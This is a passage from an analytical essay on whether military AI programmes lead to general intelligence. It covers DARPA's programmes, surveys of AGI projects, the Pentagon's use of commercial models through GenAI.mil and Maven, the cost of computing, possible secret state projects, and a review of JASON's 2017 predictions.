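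Widder and colleagues' best evidence comes from the military's calls for funding proposals. A 2024 fellowship programme invited "ambitious 'blue sky' research", but also required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An army call for basic research suggested that work on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. Another call promised money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to describe their problems as the Pentagon would, and that the word "basic" lets them avoid asking what their work is for. The researchers add that basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022, with basic research receiving about a third as much as applied.

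These calls openly mention artillery and battlefields, but a sponsor's motive does not determine what a discovery will be good for. At IPTO, Licklider also gave a military reason for funding AI, yet researchers largely chose their own problems, and their results spread far beyond the armed forces. DARPA's 2026 call also restates a policy of leaving the publication of fundamental research as unrestricted as possible, which allows civilians to use the results.

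This reply counts against the idea that military money can buy only narrow military knowledge. A better way to interpret laser measurements, for example, could help gunners, surveyors and the makers of driverless cars. The reply does not answer the moral argument, because a researcher whose work has many uses may still be helping the army that paid for it. Widder and colleagues studied what the Pentagon asked for, not what researchers did with the money, and they acknowledge that examining the contracts would deepen the research. Their evidence shows that sponsors steer the choice of topics, but it does not show how broad the resulting methods are.

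### What General Selva meant by general AI

Some officials have said that they do not want AGI. On April 3, 2017, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke about AI at a Georgetown University event. C4ISRNET (2017), a defence news site, then reported that the military was "not interested" in what he called general AI.

Those words are the reporter's summary. Selva had an unusual definition of general AI, which he described as a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong" and compared to the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot assassin in *Terminator 2*. His main concern was that someone might build a weapon that killed without a human decision. He did not discuss a machine that could do many kinds of intellectual work under human direction.

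According to C4ISRNET, Selva wanted narrow AI that would help people recognise patterns in an enemy's behaviour and make faster decisions. Doing this well for a whole war might require broad abilities, since the patterns could be in troop movements, speeches or fuel purchases. His remarks, now more than nine years old, are good evidence that a senior officer in 2017 did not want a machine with its own moral judgement, but weak evidence that the armed forces did not want one with broad abilities.

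### Counting AGI projects

The surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, are more systematic. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, most academic or corporate. The 2020 update by Fitzgerald and colleagues found the 72 projects in 37 countries mentioned earlier, including the nine with identifiable military connections.

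Between June and September 2020, the researchers searched the AGI field's journal and conference papers, the web, a database of companies and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had published or updated anything visible since the start of 2018. They counted any military funding or collaboration as a connection, even if it was unrelated to AGI.

Soar and Cyc had the main military connections outside basic research. Soar's spin-off company advertised military applications. The developers of Cyc, a very large hand-built collection of everyday knowledge, had worked for US defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism. Two Chinese brain-research projects had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. None of the four largest AGI projects, which included OpenAI and DeepMind, was among the nine.

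But nine is a minimum, because the researchers could not determine whether another 61 projects had military connections, though they thought many of those probably had none. They confirmed that two projects had none. They also searched mainly in English and relied on public information, which can miss projects. The 2020 survey found 25 projects from 2017 that the first survey had missed, six of which had no public presence at the time.

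The survey also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. This was reasonable, since there were far too many to examine one by one, but it means a military programme could have contributed a great deal to general-purpose models without appearing in the survey.

One project in the 2017 survey, DSO-CA, belonged to Singapore's national defence laboratory, but it was apparently inactive by 2020 because its leader had left. A government that urgently wanted AGI would presumably have replaced him. The surveys therefore support only the conclusion that no large military AGI project was publicly visible in 2020, the year GPT-3 appeared. They cannot show whether governments changed their minds afterwards.

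### Military research that aimed at generality

Some military researchers wanted more general machines. In 2018 Paul Yaworsky of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a paper that tried to bridge the gap between ordinary AI and general intelligence. He proposed that intelligence has a hierarchical structure and that describing it would help engineers build better models. The Next Web's *The US Air Force is working on general artificial intelligence* (2018) notes, despite its headline, that the paper contained no algorithms. Yaworsky wrote that people did not yet understand intelligence well enough to model it. His paper shows that an air force scientist could work on general intelligence, but not that the air force was trying to build it.

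DARPA's interest was much more substantial. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a $2 billion campaign. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces $2B campaign to develop next wave of AI technologies* reports that DARPA's director, Steven Walker, wanted to turn computers from "specialized tools" into "partners in problem-solving". He said that training a machine for every eventuality was costly and ultimately impossible, and that DARPA wanted machines that could recognise new situations and adapt to them. The target recogniser that meets an eleventh vehicle lacks almost exactly this ability. At the time, more than 20 DARPA programmes were trying to advance AI itself, and over 60 were applying it.

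Lifelong Learning Machines, which DARPA launched in 2017, was one of two programmes from this period that directly addressed parts of general intelligence. It sought systems that would keep learning while in use and apply old skills to new tasks without losing those skills. In 2023 Megan Baker and colleagues used a common set of measures to compare five lifelong-learning systems. They described a familiar trade-off: a system that protects its old skills tends to be worse at acquiring new ones. The programme gave researchers better ways to measure the problem, but it did not produce a machine that could go on learning any job.

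DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, tried two approaches. Some teams built programs meant to learn about objects, places and people's intentions as infants do in their first 18 months. Others collected everyday knowledge from text and from people, so that a program could answer questions about ordinary life. COMET, which Antoine Bosselut and colleagues presented in 2019 with partial funding from the programme, followed the second approach. Given an event such as one person complimenting another, it suggested likely causes and effects. Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of its best suggestions about such events.

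Bosselut's team built COMET by further training OpenAI's first GPT model on examples of common sense. DARPA had asked for a general ability and got part of it by paying researchers to adapt a model that was already fairly broad. These programmes deliberately pursue separate ingredients of general intelligence rather than the whole. As late as 2023, one of DARPA's offices considered talk of being close to full AGI "a bit more optimistic than reality".

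### DARPA's programmes in 2026

In May 2026 DARPA renamed its information office IPTO, the name it had under Licklider. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, says it will build on the original office's legacy (DARPA, 2026), but it has not returned to Licklider's way of funding research. In its call for proposals the following month, the office asked for AI that uses much less energy, gives soldiers trustworthy and understandable results, and works on devices in the field. It also asked for ways to stop machines from acting against human interests.

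DARPA judges these proposals first on scientific merit and then on relevance to its mission. It rejects short initial applications that are generic or show no understanding of a particular mission. The call leaves room for ambitious work, since it welcomes unconventional ideas and excludes research that would bring only gradual improvement. But a laboratory that simply asked for money to study intelligence would probably be rejected at the first review.

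AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation, has similar priorities. The agencies met representatives of leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations, and agreed on 15 research problems for universities. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) groups them under three headings: understanding why a model behaves as it does, keeping it under control, and making it withstand deliberate attacks. None of the three is about making models broader. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, explains that the leading companies already build the large and highly capable models. In a talk, Marge (2026) argued that commercial AI is optimised for speed and usefulness, while national security needs verifiable trust, which the market will not supply by itself.

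Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026) describes another programme, DICE, which studies how large numbers of AI agents can work together without central control. Combining agents could produce new abilities, but the programme is mainly about coordination and resilience.

This division of labour makes sense for DARPA because companies already spend far more on large models than it could, and it has a stronger reason than most of their customers to care whether a model works under attack. Although the research starts with general models that others have built, it may still contribute to AGI indirectly, since people will trust a model with more kinds of work if they can understand and control it.

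Some politicians want the Pentagon to consider doing more. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a member of Congress from North Carolina, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security and to compare American progress with China's. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, which is a far more practical definition than Selva's, based on a self-aware machine. The proposal would also require Pentagon officials to assess whether the department should lead a secure project to develop AGI, which suggests that Harrigan knew of no such project already under way.

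## Where armed forces get general systems today, and whether a state would build its own

DARPA can leave building large models to companies because the Pentagon can buy them. For much of the 20th century, new computing technology tended to pass from military projects to civilian ones. But companies train most general-purpose models for civilian customers, and armed forces adapt them afterwards.

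Adapting the model is a small task compared with training it. The armed force runs the model on computers approved for sensitive information, connects it to its own documents and software, tests it, and decides who may use it for what. It may also fine-tune the model on military material.

### The contracts of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with leading American AI companies. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the companies may have received much less.

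The office wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out several steps with little supervision, such as collecting figures from several databases and drafting a report. It was paying the companies to apply models they had already developed, and hoped the companies would also learn more about national security problems. What they learned could influence later models a little, but paying for this work is very different from commissioning a general intelligence.

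### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal where its staff can use commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of people eligible to use them at three million.

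James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, mostly through "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. By then, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. Officials may have counted users differently, but either number means that more than half of the eligible staff had tried it.

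The work is mostly ordinary. The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to fill out travel forms. The portal is approved for sensitive unclassified information. Mazol said the department would also put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

The GenAI.mil portal is good evidence that a large military organisation wants AI with broad abilities. The organisation's staff have thousands of small jobs that nobody would write a requirement for, and one general model can help with many of them. In April 2026 a senior official said staff had already used the portal to create 100,000 agents to help with their work.

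Cost may push the Pentagon partway back toward narrow systems. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, told the same conference that there was not enough computing capacity to put AI into everything, and that the department needed models of the right size and scope for each job. A small model can still be general-purpose, but if 10,000 people fill out the same form every day, it will often be cheaper to build a program that handles only that form.

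### Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow programme to develop software that could pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone video, because the Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines images with other intelligence.

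The system now does much more than recognise objects. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for commanding forces, tracking events on the battlefield and combining intelligence from many sources. More than 100,000 people use it, as Harper reported in September 2026. The Pentagon's leaders have ordered officials to make it a program of record, which will give it its own line in the budget instead of experimental funding.

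Maven grew from a program for finding objects in drone video into a system that helps run military operations because people added maps, databases, planning tools and links to other systems over nine years. The recognition software did not learn the new jobs, so Maven does not show a target recogniser extending to other tasks. People also added a language model. The Next Web reported that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the US war on Iran that began in February 2026. Claude could discuss almost any subject before anyone connected it to Maven.

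Maven helped the Pentagon use general models because it already had users, data and computer networks when good language models became available. A defence ministry without such a platform would have needed longer to start using Claude, but it could have bought the same model.

### Who controls a commercial model

Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use any model it bought for all lawful purposes. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

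The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California ruled against the government, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

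A navy that orders a mine detector writes the requirement and can take it to another supplier if the first proves difficult. Anthropic, by contrast, had made the important decisions about Claude before the Pentagon became a customer, including what to train it on and which requests it should refuse. The government could not build its own Claude, but it could keep Claude off its networks and make it harder for Anthropic to work with defence contractors.

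The Pentagon did not need to build its own model, because three other companies were willing to supply similar ones. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. Competition between suppliers therefore weakens the case for a state model. The case would be much stronger if one company moved far ahead of the others, or if they all insisted on the same restrictions.

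### Money and computing

Companies now spend far more than DARPA did on its old programmes. The table compares Anthropic's revenue, which Fortune reported from a securities filing in November 2026, with two government programmes. The conversions to 2026 money are rough.

| | Period | Amount at the time | In 2026 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | 1942 to 1946 | About $2 billion | About $35 billion |
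| Strategic Computing | 1983 to 1993 | $1 billion | Nearly $3 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic took in as much revenue about every 15 days as Strategic Computing spent in ten years, adjusted for inflation. At that rate, the $200 million ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon contract equals about one day's revenue.

Much of Anthropic's revenue goes on running models for customers rather than on research. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. Two such quarters would cost about as much as the Manhattan Project. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

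The difference in computing is just as large. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. El Capitan, which the US government uses for nuclear weapons research, was the fastest machine on the public world ranking in late 2025 and draws about 30 megawatts. Power is only a rough measure of computing, and El Capitan is built for very precise simulations rather than for training language models. But these differences are too small to account for a gap of about 30 times.

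A rich state might still be able to afford to compete. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, but it has so far chosen to buy access to models and leave most of the development costs to companies and their investors.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, so the new name might suggest that the Pentagon has such a machine or has started a programme to build one.

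The name comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the new term incorporates the existing federal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, given objectives set by people.

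This definition is extremely broad. In federal documents, Super Intelligence now includes a recogniser that can name ten vehicles, because the recogniser makes predictions for an objective that people have set. The term also covers chess programs and spam filters.

The order also told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days. A later definition could be narrower, but Congress would have to pass it.

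Nothing else about the office points to a new kind of machine. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the department has "moved beyond experimental prototypes", which describes how widely it uses AI. The office still runs Maven and a data platform, and Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that existing programmes and requests for bids continue. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Even that seems generous, since the renaming came with no plan or budget for building superintelligence.

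### Proposals for an American AGI programme

Some American advisers want the government to pursue AGI deliberately. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China did. The commission listed this first among its main recommendations.

The details were less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to give the government authority to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. The government would supply money and priority, and companies would still do most of the work. (Companies also built and ran much of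 the original Manhattan Project, but the army directed it and owned the results.)

Congress has not created such a programme. Instead, the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, what adversaries such as China are doing to reach it, and how the Pentagon should adopt and govern such systems while keeping people in control of them. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. Harrigan's proposal of June 2026 would also have officials consider a Pentagon-led project.

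The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is civilian. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine government data, supercomputers and AI to speed up scientific research. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the department quickly enlisted Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies as partners, so the government has so far preferred to work with existing laboratories.

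### What China is trying to build

The commission's argument depended on there being a race with China. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, objected soon afterwards that its report gave little evidence that the Chinese government was racing towards AGI. Public evidence since then has been mixed.

China's government wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's language models.

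Some public money goes to research on general intelligence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, openly aims at AGI, though through a different approach from the large language models that dominate the field. But it is a research institute, far too small to resemble a Manhattan Project.

The Chinese government's larger plans emphasise using AI. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, and to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 90% by 2030. China's most explicit pursuit of AGI is at companies such as DeepSeek, whose founder has described AGI as the firm's goal.

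The Chinese armed forces appear to adapt general models much as the Pentagon does. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned Llama, a language model that Meta lets people download, on military dialogues. They intended the result, ChatBIT, for intelligence work and advice on operations. The model was small and already old, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese military has now, but, as in the Pentagon's case, it came from a civilian company.

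A crash programme would also need chips that China finds hard to get. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The Chinese state could pool chips from many sites, but it would have to take them from companies using them to develop their own models.

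### Would a state programme succeed?

The best reason to think a state could succeed is that developers now have a method for turning computing power into broader abilities, which DARPA lacked in 1983. A government could hire people who know the method and pay to use it at a larger scale.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates what the United States could train if it spent the same share of its economy on the project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, such a project could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Much of its advantage over American companies would come from pooling chips. The companies divide their chips among competing models and use many of them to serve customers, whereas a government could devote most of them to a single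 training run.

A state also has legal powers that companies lack. It can require suppliers to fill its orders first, speed up permits for power stations and guard its researchers' work against foreign spies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued, largely on security grounds, that no government would leave such a powerful technology to start-ups with weak protection against theft. He predicted that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

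But the companies have since raised large sums. Anthropic's commitments alone would pay for more than three years of Epoch's imagined project. Chip factories take years to build, so some of the chips a government bid for now would have gone into AI data centres anyway.

Hiring would be another difficulty. The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, only 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 38% in China. Many of those from abroad have become citizens, but a secret project would still exclude a large share of the best people, and others would refuse to join. The Pentagon would also struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, where senior researchers can earn many millions of dollars a year.

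A single project would also lose the benefits of competition. Leading laboratories copy each other's successful ideas and avoid some of each other's mistakes. Millions of customers find faults in the laboratories' models, and their payments fund the next ones. A government project might recreate some of this with competing teams, as DARPA did in speech recognition, but it would have fewer users, and no team would go out of business for choosing the wrong design.

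Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country openly raced for a decisive advantage, its rivals would try to stop it before it succeeded. They might sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. Commercial data centres are vulnerable to the same attacks, but a declared military project would give rivals a much clearer reason to attack.

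A government that enlisted the leading companies could probably at least match them, mainly because it would be using their people, chips and methods. A ministry that tried to build a rival laboratory from nothing would probably remain behind them for years. The state's old target recognisers and planning systems would not contribute much in either case.

### Could a state hide such a programme?

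The 2020 survey found no large military AGI project, but this is little evidence against a secret one, because spending is fairly easy to hide, at least in a large defence budget. The United States, for example, did not admit until 1992 that it had been running an expensive spy satellite agency for over 30 years.

The chips would be harder to hide. If each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws just under two kilowatts, a data centre as large as Colossus 2 holds about half a million of them. Very few companies can design or make the best AI chips, so an order of that size would show up in their sales figures or delay other customers' orders, and many people at the factories would know about it.

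A data centre that needs nearly a gigawatt is also visible from outside, because it requires power lines, substations or its own generators, as well as a large cooling system. Epoch AI uses satellite pictures and public permits to estimate the size of such sites. A government could keep permits secret, but it could not easily conceal the buildings or the heat they release. What the computers were doing would be easier to conceal. Journalists described the site of the National Security Agency's 65-megawatt data centre in Utah in detail before it opened, but the agency's work there remained secret.

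A secret project can also be exposed when its researchers stop publishing or leave their jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and was hidden from nearly all Americans, but Soviet spies worked inside it. A secret AGI project would need fewer people, perhaps a few thousand, but many of the best AI researchers are well known, and their colleagues would notice if a hundred of them disappeared from the same few companies.

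A government could avoid much of this by hiding the project inside a company. The data centre would already exist, the chips would be part of an ordinary order and the researchers would keep their jobs. A classified contract could pay for a separate version of the company's next model, and outsiders would see only a large AI company doing its normal work. A state could also steal a finished model, or download a publicly released one, and train it further with far fewer chips.

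A second-rate programme would also be easier to hide than a leading one because the computing needed to match an older model falls as methods improve. But a military with a secret model two years behind the commercial ones would gain little except control over it. A large, fully separate project that is well ahead of the companies is therefore unlikely, though not impossible. Secret work at or through a leading laboratory is much more plausible, and the absence of public evidence is only weak evidence against it.

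### Does military demand speed up the companies?

Even if armed forces never build a general model, they might bring AGI closer by paying companies and giving governments a reason to hurry. Integrated circuits are a good precedent. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. Its orders paid for companies to learn how to make chips cheaply enough for other buyers, and by 1966 the government was buying only about half.

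Contracts cannot have the same effect on language models, because military customers are now a small part of the market. The four awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than 5% of what Anthropic alone took in during one quarter of 2026. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, while OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use its products every week. Classified work may pay better than these figures suggest, and a government contract can reassure other customers, but the companies would have had ample reason to build general models without the Pentagon.

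Rivalry probably has a stronger influence, through policy rather than purchases. Graham reports that when people called in 2026 for AI development to slow down, Stanley replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". If governments accept such arguments and approve power stations faster or reject limits on training, every leading laboratory could speed up at once, at almost no cost to the defence budget. Rivalry can also slow AI down. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, largely for military reasons, which has left Chinese developers with less computing power.

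It is hard to say how much faster the companies are moving because of this. They have strong commercial reasons to compete, and officials also promote AI for economic growth, so the armed forces do not account for every favourable policy. The effect would be largest if military fears stopped governments from agreeing to a slowdown they would otherwise accept. But those fears concern what a rival could do with very capable general models, so they would be much the same if neither side had ever funded narrow systems such as target recognisers.

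## What past failures and successes allow one to predict

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON, its scientific advisory group, how far AI research had progressed towards general intelligence. JASON reported in January 2017, five months before Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The report is the most direct official answer to whether narrow military systems lead to general intelligence, and enough time has passed to check it.

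### What the Pentagon asked

The request came from the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Officials there wrote that intelligent robots worked reasonably well in structured, narrow settings but had trouble in the open, uncertain ones that mattered most to the armed forces. They said that to build agents that could cope with many environments, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". So a major sponsor of narrow AI thought that more of it would not be enough to build such agents.

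The officials asked four groups of questions, and most of JASON's answers were negative. Researchers had not made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would require. Deep learning worked in some open settings, such as city driving, but not because anyone had built elements of general intelligence. Nobody understood human social thinking well enough to design machines that users would trust, and methods for checking that AI systems behave correctly were immature.

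JASON based these answers on unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and did not examine any weapons or other systems under development. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the study, called JASON's reports "purely advisory" but often influential.

### Five claims checked against events

| What JASON claimed in 2017 | How it looks in December 2026 |
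|---|---|
| Existing autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" towards AGI | Held |
| Deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly" | Failed, unless AGI must set its own goals |
| AI was advancing separately in each domain | True in 2017, false by 2020 |
| The Pentagon's AGI research portfolio should be modest | Reasonable for the research then called AGI |
| Leading research would increasingly need large organisations with data and chips | Held |

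JASON defined AGI both as the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can and as the ability to set goals independently and pursue them over a long time. The difference matters here because a machine could meet the first definition without meeting the second. The Federation of American Scientists blurred the definition further when it summarised the report, writing that "sentient machines" were a long way off, although neither of JASON's definitions requires a machine to feel anything.

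The claim about weapons holds on either definition. JASON's examples were a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier, the submarine tracker Sea Hunter, and a South Korean sentry gun that can ask people for a password and shoot those who answer wrongly. JASON pointed out that "autonomy" can mean freedom to choose one's goals or merely automatic behaviour under complicated rules, and that these machines were autonomous only in the second sense. They were also narrow, and the general-purpose models that came later do not appear to draw on them.

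JASON's claim about deep learning was badly wrong if AGI means breadth of ability. The group saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. Less than four years later GPT-3, a deep neural network, could do a wide range of language tasks, and the leading general-purpose models still use deep learning. The claim is easier to defend if AGI requires independent goals, since people mostly give today's models their tasks. But that definition gives breadth little weight, and the Pentagon had asked about versatile agents.

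JASON was right in 2017 that AI was advancing separately in each domain. AlphaGo's victory did not improve speech recognition, and each new image recogniser needed its own labels. GPT-3 broke this pattern because a single training run improved performance on dozens of tasks. Models are still better at some kinds of work than others, but developers no longer have to start from scratch for each kind.

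JASON recommended spending modestly on AGI, and events cannot prove a recommendation true or false. The Pentagon planned to stay ahead of its rivals by using fast-reacting machines and having people and machines work together, and JASON thought this strategy did not depend on AGI. It preferred research on AI that helps people do their jobs. This looks fairly sensible. The field called AGI research in 2017 was small and included projects such as Soar, and more money for it would probably not have produced language models.

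JASON was wrong to treat helping people and general intelligence as largely separate aims. The tools that now help Pentagon staff with everyday work through GenAI.mil are general-purpose models.

JASON's best prediction was about resources. It recommended that the Pentagon give researchers shared data and computing, much as MOSIS had given them shared access to chip production. Companies have since spent so much on these that such a service could hardly have kept up.

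JASON underestimated general systems that nobody had built yet and overestimated self-driving cars, a narrow technology that already looked impressive. It wrote that policy was holding the cars back more than technology was, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until late 2020. Elsewhere in the same report, JASON was more cautious and expected autonomous army vehicles to need at least another decade of difficult work.

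### What JASON overlooked

JASON knew about most of the ideas behind GPT-3. It explained how a neural network could learn a language model by taking in a sentence one word at a time and predicting the next word, and noted that the network could then help translate the sentence or answer questions about it. It also summarised the method behind deep learning's successes, which was to use very large networks and enormous amounts of data, and build in few assumptions. GPT-3 applied that method to next-word prediction.

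JASON did not expect this partly because it thought deep learning depended on large labelled data sets, apart from some special cases. If people have to label examples for every new task, progress will tend to stay within separate domains. Next-word prediction removed this obstacle because ordinary text already contains the words to be predicted.

JASON may also have looked for general intelligence in the wrong part of the field. It classed AGI as a small part of research on knowledge representation and reasoning and listed language processing separately, but general-purpose models later came from language processing.

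The history of neural networks, which JASON recounts, was a reason for caution. The earliest networks, called perceptrons, could not learn a rule as simple as "answer yes if exactly one of these two inputs is yes". When researchers understood this in 1969, interest in neural networks collapsed for about a decade. But networks with a middle layer of suitable units can learn the rule easily.

Researchers had the basic parts of modern deep networks by the 1980s, but they lacked enough labelled data and fast enough chips to make them work well. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, although someone in 2005 could have concluded from two decades of mostly modest results that neural networks would never achieve much.

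### The argument from past failures

Many people who doubt that narrow programmes lead to AGI rely on something like this argument:

1. Armed forces and companies have run many narrow AI programmes since the 1950s.
2. None of these programmes has produced general intelligence.
3. Future narrow programmes will resemble past ones in the ways that matter.
4. So future narrow programmes will probably not produce general intelligence either.

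This argument is inductive, so its premises are supposed to make the conclusion likely, but the conclusion could be false even if they are all true. Andrew Owen Martin, an officer of a British AI society, made a stronger claim when he told Motherboard in 2017 that AGI was impossible and compared it to digging a tunnel to the moon. The inductive argument concludes only that narrow programmes are unlikely to produce AGI.

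There have been many narrow programmes, but whether any has produced general intelligence depends on what "produced" means. No target recogniser or chess program has turned into a general system. But researchers working on speech recognition and translation developed methods that others used to build general-purpose models. Anyone who counts contributing methods as producing the result, and counts those models as general, cannot accept the second premise, that no narrow programme has produced general intelligence.

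Requiring AGI to beat experts at everything sets a much higher threshold, which makes the premise easier to defend but less informative. If nobody has built such a system yet, then no programme of any kind has produced AGI, including those that aimed directly at generality, such as the General Problem Solver, Soar and DARPA's generic expert system. One therefore cannot conclude from their record that the narrow programmes failed because they were narrow.

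### The first-step fallacy

Sceptics often quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published his first major critique of AI in 1965 through RAND, a think tank largely funded by the US Air Force. He later described a "first-step fallacy", an idea he took from the machine translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that any improvement must bring the goal closer. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

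Dreyfus thought there was no such path because, in his view, people understand any situation against a background of common sense and bodily skill, and the early programs succeeded by working on small problems that left this background out. The 1954 translation demonstration, which used hand-picked sentences, fits his description well.

His warning applies to anyone who concludes that AGI is closer because a target recogniser has improved. But it doesn't support the claim that narrow work never contributes. IBM's crude trigram model of the 1970s must have looked very much like the kind of work he warned about, yet it did the same basic task as GPT-3. Deep Blue was far more impressive but contributed much less to general-purpose AI.

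To judge whether a narrow success will lead to broader abilities, one has to ask why the method works and what would improve it. Once researchers had better networks, more text and computing power allowed language models to learn about more of the world, whereas a faster Deep Blue would only have searched more chess positions. This test is much easier to apply in hindsight, but it is still better than judging a system by how hard its task seems.

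### Why solved tasks stop counting as intelligence

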